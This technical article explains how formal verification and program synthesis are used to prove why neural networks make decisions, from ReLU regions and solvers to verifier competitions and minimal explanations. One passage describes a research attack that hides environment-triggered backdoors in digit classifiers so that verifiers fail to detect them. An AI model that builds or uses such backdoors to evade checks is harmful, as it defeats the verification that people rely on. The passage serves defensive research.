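# Explaining neural network decisions with program synthesis and formal verification

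## What does it mean to explain a network's decision with a proof or a program?

Formal verification means proving what a program does on every input it could receive. Program synthesis starts from a description of some behaviour and searches for a program that has it. Both fields developed around hand-written software. Since about 2018, researchers have also applied them to trained neural networks, to establish why a network produced one output rather than another and to express the reason in a form that someone else can check.

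Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features (the pixels of an image, the entries on a loan application), and assigns the input to one of a few classes. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for doing this by adjusting the network's parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples with known answers. The trained network is still a program, though Albarghouthi (2021) calls it an ugly one in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. It is a graph of simple arithmetic operations, without the open-ended loops of ordinary code.

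### ReLU networks and their linear regions

The nodes of that graph are units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total z through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. In a ReLU network, all the hidden units (those between input and output) work this way.

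A loan network small enough to check by hand will serve as an example. It has three features, income, debt and credit, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

score = max(0, income − debt) + max(0, credit − 0.5) − 0.3

A positive score means approval. Applicant A, with income 0.9, debt 0.2 and credit 0.9, scores 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.8 and gets the loan. Applicant B, with income 0.5, debt 0.4 and credit 0.3, scores 0.1 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.2 and does not.

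The list of which hidden units are on and which are off for a given input is its activation pattern. Two units allow four patterns, and within each of them the maxima disappear from the formula:

| First unit (income − debt) | Second unit (credit − 0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | income − debt + credit − 0.8 |
| on | off | income − debt − 0.3 |
| off | on | credit − 0.8 |
| off | off | −0.3 |

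A belongs to the first row and B to the second. Inputs that share one activation pattern form a linear region, because the network is a single linear function on them.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature, and the choice of definition changes the count. Their example, a network with two inputs and six hidden units, has seven regions if one counts activation patterns and three if one counts distinct linear functions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share an activation pattern an "activation region" and prove that it is always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. One linear inequality per hidden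 unit fully describes the region, which is much of the reason ReLU networks are suited to proof.

The difficulty is the number of regions, because a network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. For 60 units, that is more than a billion billion. Hanin and Rolnick counted far fewer regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks trained to read handwritten digits. The count was roughly half the square of the number of units, which would be about 1,800 for 60 units. However, this lower count depends on the slice having few dimensions. When the features outnumber the units, as they do for the full image, their bound on the average count is no better than 2ⁿ.

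### Why the arithmetic is not an explanation

Anyone who has a network's weights can write out the complete computation behind a decision. For applicant A, it takes one line. But that line covers only A's actual inputs, so it does not show whether A would still have got the loan with a higher debt, or whether income mattered at all given such a good credit record. Larger networks also require much longer computations. The mortgage network in Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh's *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* (2018) passes 21 features through five layers of 200 ReLUs, which takes more than 160,000 multiplications for a single applicant. Zhang and colleagues remark that showing a person this sequence gives little insight that the person could act on.

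An explanation therefore has to cover a range of inputs and still be short enough to read. The popular method is to run the network on many altered copies of the input and summarise the results.

### What sampling offers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The procedure removes random parts of the input, such as words from a text or patches from an image, and records the classifier's output on each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula with only a few terms, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and the formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, and it finds faults. For example, it showed that a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting"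 and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. A linear fit can also miss the effect of larger changes, as it does for applicant B. B's second unit is off, so small changes to credit have no effect, and a fit close around B gives credit a weight of zero. But with credit of 0.75 instead of 0.3, B would score 0.05 and get the loan. A second run may also return different weights because it draws different samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME has several sources of uncertainty.

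SHAP, the subject of Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep their values and the others take values from reference data. Feature i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

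where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features. This is the feature's contribution averaged over every order in which the n features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee carried over a uniqueness theorem: no other additive scheme has shares that sum to the output, gives nothing to a missing feature, and never lowers a feature's share when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

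A's score is 1.0 higher than B's. With B as the only reference point, exact Shapley values attribute 0.4 of this difference to income, 0.2 to debt and 0.4 to credit. Although income and credit receive equal values, credit of 0.9 guarantees the loan whatever the income and debt, because the second unit contributes 0.4 by itself. Income of 0.9 does not guarantee the loan, since an applicant with that income, debt of 1 and credit of 0 does not get it. Shapley values do not reveal this difference because they are averages.

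Exact values are also rare in practice, because the number of sets S doubles with every added feature. Nearly everyone estimates them instead, often assuming that features are independent. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, note that a single run of an estimator doesn't show how much its results vary. Their algorithm uses verification techniques to compute proven upper and lower bounds on the true value and tighten them. It reached exact values for small networks with up to 2²⁵ combinations of features, and for one dataset with 2⁶⁰ combinations it bounded every value to within 10% of the network's output. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it found no tight bounds.

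*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), published two years after LIME by the same researchers, explains a prediction with an if-then rule instead of linear coefficients. The method builds the rule one condition at a time, sampling inputs that satisfy it until there is enough statistical evidence that at least 95% of such inputs share the prediction. For a model that predicts bad loans, one rule was that a FICO score (a US credit rating) of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". Unlike a linear formula, a rule makes clear which inputs it applies to. In the paper's user study, people who saw these rules predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations.

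But the remaining 5% can matter. Suppose income, debt and credit in the loan network vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The rule "credit above 0.78 means approval" then holds for about 95.4% of the applicants it covers, so it would pass a 95% requirement given enough samples. Yet an applicant with credit 0.79, income 0.2 and debt 0.6 satisfies the rule, scores −0.01 and is rejected. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes all exceptions. No finite number of samples could establish that, but a one-sentence proof can: the first term of the score is never negative, and with credit above 0.8 the second term exceeds the 0.3 needed for approval.

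### Verification and synthesis

That sentence is a small piece of formal verification. Albarghouthi traces the practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program always stops and outputs the factorial of its input. Turing reasoned about each instruction separately and then combined the results, and proofs about programs still follow this style. Nobody can prove that an image classifier is correct, because "a picture of a cat" has no mathematical definition as the factorial does. Researchers instead try to prove narrower properties, such as that a collision-avoidance network turns the aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

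Explaining a network's decision doesn't require defining the correct decision. We can't prove whether applicant A deserved the loan, but we can try to prove that A's credit was enough to get it, because that depends only on the network.

A verifier is a program that tries to answer such questions. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) gives their general form: for all inputs x that satisfy a precondition, the output f(x) satisfies a postcondition. In the loan example, the precondition is credit > 0.8 and the postcondition is score > 0. The verifier proves the statement, finds a counterexample, or stops without doing either. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) labels these results "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

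A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. An explanation that claims a guarantee needs soundness, which is easy to achieve on its own, since a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness is harder. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a complete verifier to finish in finite time for any network, but that can still be longer than anyone will wait. Kwiatkowska and Zhang observe that incomplete methods scale to larger networks because they approximate.

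A verifier checks an existing claim, and program synthesis can supply that claim. The user gives the synthesizer a specification, such as a set of input-output examples, and often a grammar that limits the form of the answer and therefore the size of the search. *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Neider and Ghosh, 2020) describes a loop between a synthesizer and a checker. The synthesizer proposes a candidate that fits all the examples so far. The checker looks for an input on which the candidate is wrong, and any counterexample it finds is added to the examples for the next round.

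Suppose we want to describe the loan network using only comparisons. A first candidate program might approve an applicant if credit exceeds 0.8 or if income exceeds debt by more than 0.3. An applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.4 and credit 0.7 is a counterexample, because the network approves them with a score of 0.1 but they meet neither condition. The next candidate also approves if income − debt + credit exceeds 0.8. This program has no counterexample, so it agrees with the network on every possible applicant.

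### The kinds of explanation

A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values, if kept fixed, guarantee the same decision however the other features vary. For applicant A, credit alone is sufficient. Every such guarantee holds over a particular set of altered inputs, called the perturbation region. For A, this region lets income and debt take any value from 0 to 1. For an image, it may allow only a slight change to each pixel, which makes the guarantee weaker.

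People who have just been rejected tend to want a correction instead, which is a change to the input that reverses the decision. If B's debt had been 0.1 rather than 0.4, the score would have been 0.1 and B would have got the loan.

The comparisons that describe the loan network form a surrogate program, which is a short, readable program that imitates a network or part of one. This surrogate matches the loan network exactly, but for a network of realistic size, a short program will usually disagree with the network on some inputs. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it agrees with what the network computes.

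Proofs can also be about a network's internal components. A circuit is a subset of these components that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. In the loan network, the first hidden unit alone decides every application with credit of 0.5 or less, because the second unit is then off. Such a claim is much harder to establish for a network with thousands of units, but it has the same logical form as the others, and a verifier can in principle test it.

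### Origins

Methods for explaining networks' decisions borrowed their tools from work on proving networks safe. Zhang and colleagues (2018) started with people whom a network turns down for a mortgage or a college place, arguing that an applicant who gets the loan doesn't much care why. They computed corrections for ReLU networks of 800 to 4,096 units. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, looked for sufficient features instead. They objected that LIME and similar heuristics don't guarantee quality. They translated the network into constraints and used a solver to confirm which features they could drop. Abduction is reasoning from an outcome back to facts that would account for it. The networks in these experiments had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

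Neider and Ghosh judged in 2020 that networks in real use were too large for this kind of symbolic reasoning. They kept the synthesis loop but treated the network as a black box and replaced the proof with a statistical test on random inputs, so their formulas are nearly right with high probability. As with Anchors, the error rate is stated, and some inputs may still violate the formula. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which compares verified sufficient explanations with those from Anchors, still describes provable explanations as computationally demanding, because a single one typically takes many separate calls to a verifier.

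## How can a solver prove something about a trained network?

A verifier looks for an exception to a claim about a region of inputs, and it has proved the claim once it has ruled out every way an exception could arise. It can't try every input in the region because there are usually infinitely many.

### From a network to a formula

The search starts from a formula. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, assemble it from the network (with its trained weights as constants), the range allowed for each input, and the negation of the decision. Suppose we want to prove that credit of 0.9 is enough to get the loan, whatever the income and debt. The constraints are then:

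- **Network:** h₁ = max(0, income − debt), h₂ = max(0, credit − 0.5), score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.3
- **Region:** credit = 0.9, 0 ≤ income ≤ 1, 0 ≤ debt ≤ 1
- **Negated decision:** score ≤ 0

A solver looks for values that meet all these constraints at once. If some exist, the formula is satisfiable, and the values describe a counterexample, an applicant with credit of 0.9 who doesn't get the loan. If none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves that every applicant with credit of 0.9 gets the loan, because none of them scores 0 or less.

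Everything in the formula is linear except the two maxima. With credit at 0.9, h₂ is always 0.4. For h₁ there are two cases:

- If income exceeds debt, the first unit is on and the score is income − debt + 0.1, which is more than 0.1.
- Otherwise the first unit is off and the score is exactly 0.1.

Neither case allows a score of 0 or less, so the formula is unsatisfiable and credit of 0.9 is a sufficient explanation for approval. If we fix only income at 0.9, the formula is satisfiable, so that income doesn't guarantee approval.

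With more than two classes, the negated decision is "at least one other class has a higher output", so the solver has to rule this out for every other class.

### Exact solvers

A large network has far too many on/off combinations to check one by one, so exact solvers try to skip most of them.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) divides the work between two programs. One chooses "on" or "off" for some of the units, and the other checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, the solver can record which choices caused the conflict and avoid repeating that combination. General-purpose SMT solvers perform poorly on networks. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) tested one, cvc5, on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. It settled no query within two hours.

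In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and tested it on these same networks. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistency later, and splits into cases only when repairs keep failing. Its queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Its successor, Marabou, also combines SMT with linear programming, the standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. Many of the explanation methods in later sections rely on Marabou.

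Mixed-integer programming replaces each maximum with inequalities and a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. If a unit's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. An ordinary optimiser can then search for the lowest possible score. In the loan query, the first unit needs such a variable, with l = −1 and u = 1, but the second doesn't because it is always on. Knowing each unit's range in advance therefore saves work, which is why the verifiers described in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) compute these ranges first.

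Even so, exact methods quickly become intractable on realistic networks, as *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out. Its explanation method uses bounds instead.

### Bounds

Interval propagation, the simplest bounding method, passes a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one operation at a time. In the loan query, income − debt lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since h₂ is 0.4, the score lies between 0.1 and 1.1. The lower bound is positive, which proves approval without a case split.

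Intervals are often much looser than this. For example, a network might compute max(0, x) − max(0, x) with two separate units, for x between 0 and 1. Its output is always 0. But each unit has the interval from 0 to 1, and subtracting one interval from the other gives −1 to 1, because interval subtraction doesn't account for both units depending on the same x. Such errors build up in large networks until the bounds are useless.

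Linear relaxation keeps track of x by bounding each unit's output between two linear functions of the unit's input and carrying those formulas through the network instead of numbers. When x is between 0 and 1, max(0, x) equals x, so the difference is x − x = 0 and the bound is exact.

If x can also be negative, say from −1 to 1, the lines no longer fit perfectly. The best upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line can be αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound on the difference is then (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 this can reach 1, which is no better than intervals. With α = ½ it is ½ everywhere, and by symmetry the lower bound is −½. Splitting on the sign of x removes the remaining error, because the units are then either both off or both on.

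This small example contains the main ideas of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. CROWN, from 2018, is a method for propagating such lines. The α stands for the slopes, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. If the bounds don't settle a query, the verifier splits a unit into its two cases and bounds each separately, which is called branch and bound. The β stands for a way to use the constraints that each split adds. The bounds are quick to compute and settle most cases early, and a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

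Bounds computed without splitting are sound but incomplete, so they fail to prove some properties that hold. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and then computes such bounds. On the ACAS Xu queries it found 54 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found all 139.

### What the best verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of queries, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For 2026, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 queries about 553 networks. In the main track α,β-CROWN settled 94%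 of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on seven of the sets show how much depends on the network:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
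| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster, partly because hardware has improved. The verifier was allowed 116 seconds for each query and often took about two.

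The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller and have only two or three layers, yet 77 of their queries ran past the 100-second limit, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. Much depends on how many units could be either on or off within the region. For one set of queries in the competition, the designers rewrote existing networks into equivalent ones with more of these undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

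A solver can leave queries unsettled even when a network was trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six such image classifiers, and 5% were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds. On one task, widening the network raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images with a proven correct classification fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and the share of unsettled queries rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

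A proof also covers only the network in the formula. The sentence classifiers in the table receive 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the text, so the proof covers how the classifier handles those numbers but not how the language model produces them. An explanation query has the same form as these competition queries, with some of the features held fixed.

### Wrong answers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "holds" can't be checked this way, and verifiers are complicated programs with bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, made 955 such errors, partly because of a late bug in its handling of counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, made 94, and α,β-CROWN made one. The runner-up, Vibecheck,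 made none, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

These counts may miss some false proofs. In most of the sets, nobody knows the right answers, so a false "holds" is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200 vision-transformer queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and no other tool found a counterexample. But ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the set's designers had already removed most of the queries with counterexamples. They warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. Other sets in the competition contain planted counterexamples or logic puzzles with known answers, which makes false proofs easier to catch.

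### Proofs that another program can check

Proving a verifier correct is rarely feasible, because verifiers are large programs optimised for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier writes out its proof and a much simpler program checks it, so that only the checker has to be trustworthy.

Such a proof is a tree in which each branching point splits one unit into its on and off cases, and each leaf contains evidence that its linear constraints contradict one another. By Farkas' lemma, contradictory linear constraints can always be multiplied by suitable numbers and added to give an obviously false statement. In the loan query, both leaves contain the constraints score = h₁ + 0.1, h₁ ≥ 0 and score ≤ 0, which combine to give 0.1 ≤ 0. The checker needs only the multipliers, here all of size 1, and can do the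 sum in exact fractions.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time needed to check one leaf grows only linearly with the size of the constraints and of the numbers in them. But the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of units, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes for Marabou.

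Isac and colleagues built PICID, a verifier based on Marabou that writes proofs in a standard format an independent checker can read. They tested it on networks of 64 to 1,024 units, and more than 99% of the proofs whose checking finished were valid. The checks also caught errors, including one query where PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed. Gaps in that proof marked the cases where the mistake could have occurred.

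These guarantees make verification much slower. With 16 processor cores and up to 90 minutes per query, PICID settled 155 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The checker confirmed 98 of its 110 proofs and ran out of time or memory on 11. PICID is slower partly because it doesn't use the linear relaxations that make α,β-CROWN fast, since proofs for those are harder to write out. Its proofs also omit the simplifications it makes before the search, so users still have to trust that step.

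### Real numbers and floating point

Even a flawless proof of this kind is about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. This makes the result depend on the order of operations. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 64-bit arithmetic evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. Hardware and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and the order can change from one run to the next. Rounding can also break mathematical properties. SoftSign, an alternative to the ReLU, never decreases as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does.

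Szász and colleagues used this gap to build an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added units that compute sums like the one above. These units switch on a backdoor when the result shows that the network is running in a particular computing environment. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time, but worked normally with batches of ten.

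The researchers then ran ten verifier set-ups, including several from the CROWN family, on the altered networks. All ten detected the backdoor that depended on batch size, but none detected the one that depended on precision. They also all missed the best hidden of the backdoors that depended on the order of addition, though that backdoor did not switch on in any of the eight environments tested.

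An attacker built these networks, and rounding usually has a much smaller effect in an ordinary network. The loan proof guarantees a score of at least 0.1, and the rounding error in a network with two hidden units is too small to cancel that margin. Rounding is a greater risk when the worst case lies very close to the decision boundary, or when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat.

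Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs that violated the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly inside the region. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

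Szász and colleagues show that interval propagation is sound for a deployed network if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They do not offer a verifier that closes the gap between the verified model and the deployed network. The other approach is to verify the floating-point code itself, but general software verifiers do not yet scale to large networks.

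## Which inputs were enough to fix the decision?

Applicant A's credit of 0.9 guarantees the loan by itself, so {credit} is a sufficient explanation of the approval. The general definition has the form of a verification query. Let f be the network, x the input, c the decision f(x), and Ω the perturbation region. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if

for every x′ in Ω: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = c.

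Fixing all the features always meets this condition, because x is then the only input left. But this explains nothing, so researchers look for sets with fewer features. A sufficient explanation is minimal if dropping any one of its features means the decision is no longer guaranteed, and smallest if no other sufficient explanation has fewer features. To check that an explanation is minimal, we only need to try dropping its features one at a time. Fixing another feature never adds inputs to cover, so if we could drop two features together, we could also drop either one alone.

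The explanation depends on the region in which the features can vary. For A, each feature has so far ranged from 0 to 1. If each could change by at most 0.3, fixing any one of the three would be enough to guarantee the decision. If each could change by at most 0.2, the explanation would be empty, because A would still get the loan after any such change.

### Dropping one feature at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimal explanation with a simple loop. The loop starts with every feature fixed, then frees one feature at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the decision still holds throughout the region. The feature stays free if the decision holds and is fixed again if the verifier finds a counterexample. The loop never has to retry a feature, because freeing others later only adds inputs to the region, so the counterexample remains in it. The procedure therefore takes one query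 per feature.

The order of the features can change the result, as two runs for applicant A show:

| Run | Feature tried | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | income | debt, credit | 0.1 | free |
| | debt | credit | 0.1 | free |
| | credit | none | −0.3 | keep |
| Credit first | credit | income, debt | 0.4 | free |
| | income | debt | −0.3 | keep |
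| | debt | income | −0.3 | keep |

One run ends with {credit} and the other with {income, debt}. Both explanations are minimal, since neither income nor debt is sufficient alone, but only {credit} is smallest.

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the loop on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. The minimal explanations contained about 60% of the features on average, and a mixed-integer solver usually found each one in less than a second. Some were much shorter. When a network predicted a US Congress member's party from 16 votes, an average of 4.6 of them were enough to fix its answer.

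Images were harder to explain. The researchers trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, using images from MNIST, a standard collection with 784 pixels (28 × 28) per image. An explanation took 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of the pixels. The order in which the loop worked through the pixels changed the explanation but not its validity as a proof. Going from the top left corner to the bottom right freed the top of the image and kept the bottom, which showed little of the digit's shape. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave explanations concentrated in the middle of the image.

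### Sets of features that can flip the decision

Each counterexample in the loop gives a flipping set, meaning a set of features where some change to those features alone, within the region, produces a different decision. Applicant A has two minimal flipping sets, {income, credit} and {debt, credit}. For example, if income and credit both fall to 0, A's score is −0.3. No single feature can flip A's decision, and neither can income and debt together. Researchers call a minimal flipping set a contrastive explanation. It includes only the features, whereas a correction also includes their new values.

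A sufficient explanation must contain at least one feature from every flipping set. Otherwise, all the features in some flipping set would be free, and changing them could reverse the decision. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa. They adapted a 1980s result on diagnosing faulty systems.

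For A, the only minimal sets that hit both flipping sets are {credit} and {income, debt}, which contains one feature from each. A therefore has exactly two minimal sufficient explanations. It also follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set.

Ignatiev and colleagues had already used this link in 2019 to search for a smallest explanation. The search builds up a list of flipping sets. In each round, it picks a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every set on the list, and a verifier tests whether the chosen features are sufficient. If they aren't, the search adds the features that changed in the counterexample to the list as another flipping set.

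In one possible run for applicant A, the list starts empty, so the first proposal is to fix nothing. The verifier finds a counterexample with income 0, debt 1 and credit 0, which adds {income, debt, credit} to the list. The next proposal, {income}, fails when debt is 1 and credit is 0, which adds {debt, credit}. Then {debt} fails when income and credit are both 0, which adds {income, credit}. The only feature in all three sets is credit, and the verifier confirms that {credit} is sufficient. No sufficient explanation is smaller, because each one must include at least one feature from every flipping set and so can't be empty.

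*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that computing flipping sets this way is often more efficient than searching for a smallest explanation directly. It is still far slower than finding a minimal one. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the smallest explanations averaged 9.4 features and the minimal ones 11.4, but the smallest took almost fifty times as long to find. The search for smallest explanations didn't finish within half an hour for three of the 12 datasets, or within an hour for any MNIST image. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the overall advantage of smallest explanations was questionable.

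Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, instead compute a minimal explanation and prove how far it can be from the smallest. They use the verifier to find every single feature that can flip the decision alone, then every pair of the remaining features that can flip it together. The single-feature queries are usually quick because everything else stays fixed. Every sufficient explanation must include each of the single features and at least one member of each pair, so the size of the smallest set that meets these requirements is a lower bound on the size of any explanation. If the bound is 5 and the loop has found an explanation with 7 features, it is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest.

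For A, both pairs contain credit, so the lower bound on the set's size is 1. This proves that no set is smaller than {credit} and that {income, debt} is at most twice the smallest size.

Bassan and Katz also group related features into bundles, and the loop frees or keeps each bundle as a unit. An explanation then consists of a few bundles rather than many separate pixels, and it is still proven sufficient to fix the decision.

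### Better orders and fewer queries

Finding the smallest explanation is impractical for images, so later work tried to make the loop end with a small minimal one. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) lets each free pixel vary only within a small distance of its original value. It blanks or inverts one pixel at a time, measures how much the network's confidence in its answer falls, and then tries to free the least influential pixels first. When pixels could vary by 5% of their range, explanations found in this order contained an average of 181 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, compared with 294 for a random order. The improvement was smaller on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, with 357 pixels instead of 384.

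The explanations often include blank background pixels. To classify a digit as a 2, the network also depends on the absence of strokes that would turn it into a 0 or a 3, so some of the empty pixels have to stay fixed. VeriX returns a counterexample for every pixel it keeps, which requires no extra computation because the failed check has already produced one.

VeriX uses the exact verifier Marabou. The loop also works with an incomplete verifier, but it has to keep a feature whenever the verifier returns "unknown". The explanation is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal. When the researchers replaced Marabou with DeepPoly, which only computes bounds, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels and the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. Even with Marabou, minimality is certain only if no check reaches the time limit, which was 300 seconds in these experiments.

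*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the successor system, VeriX+, which orders the pixels better. Blanking a pixel is usually a much larger change than the region allows, so it can misrepresent the pixel's influence. VeriX+ instead lets each pixel vary alone within the region, computes a lower bound on the output for the predicted class, and tries the pixels with the highest bounds first.

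VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches, starting by trying to free half of the ordered list with a single check. If the decision holds, the whole half is free. If not, VeriX+ splits that half and tests the parts, down to single pixels where necessary. Because the order is unchanged, it finds the same explanation as the one-by-one loop, usually with far fewer checks. If every pixel has to stay, however, halving takes more checks than the one-by-one loop.

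QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm that VeriX+ offers as an alternative, also splits the pixels into halves. When it can't free one half, it tries to free the whole other half before splitting the first. This changes the order in which pixels are freed. QuickXplain tends to give slightly smaller explanations but take somewhat more time.

A further saving comes from the order in which each check rules out the rival classes. VeriX+ starts with the most likely rival, so a check that is going to fail usually fails early. On a convolutional GTSRB network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), this alone cut the average time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds. The table shows what the other changes added for the same network:

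| Order based on | Search | Pixels kept | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in confidence | one by one | 569.0 | 1,313 |
| Change in confidence | halving | 569.0 | 394 |
| Change in confidence | QuickXplain | 506.0 | 466 |
| Bounds | one by one | 355.8 | 1,431 |
| Bounds | halving | 355.8 | 251 |
| Bounds | QuickXplain | 355.3 | 330 |

The better order accounts for most of the reduction in size, and halving for most of the reduction in time. With the better order, QuickXplain shortens the explanation by less than one pixel. On a convolutional MNIST network, the better order only reduced the explanation from 106 pixels to 101. The researchers suspect the old explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

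Wu and colleagues also found that a large explanation can indicate a wrong answer. For one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network's answer was right and 399 when it was wrong. They trained a simple classifier to detect wrong answers from the explanation's size and the network's confidence, using samples in which half the answers were wrong. The classifier was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs.

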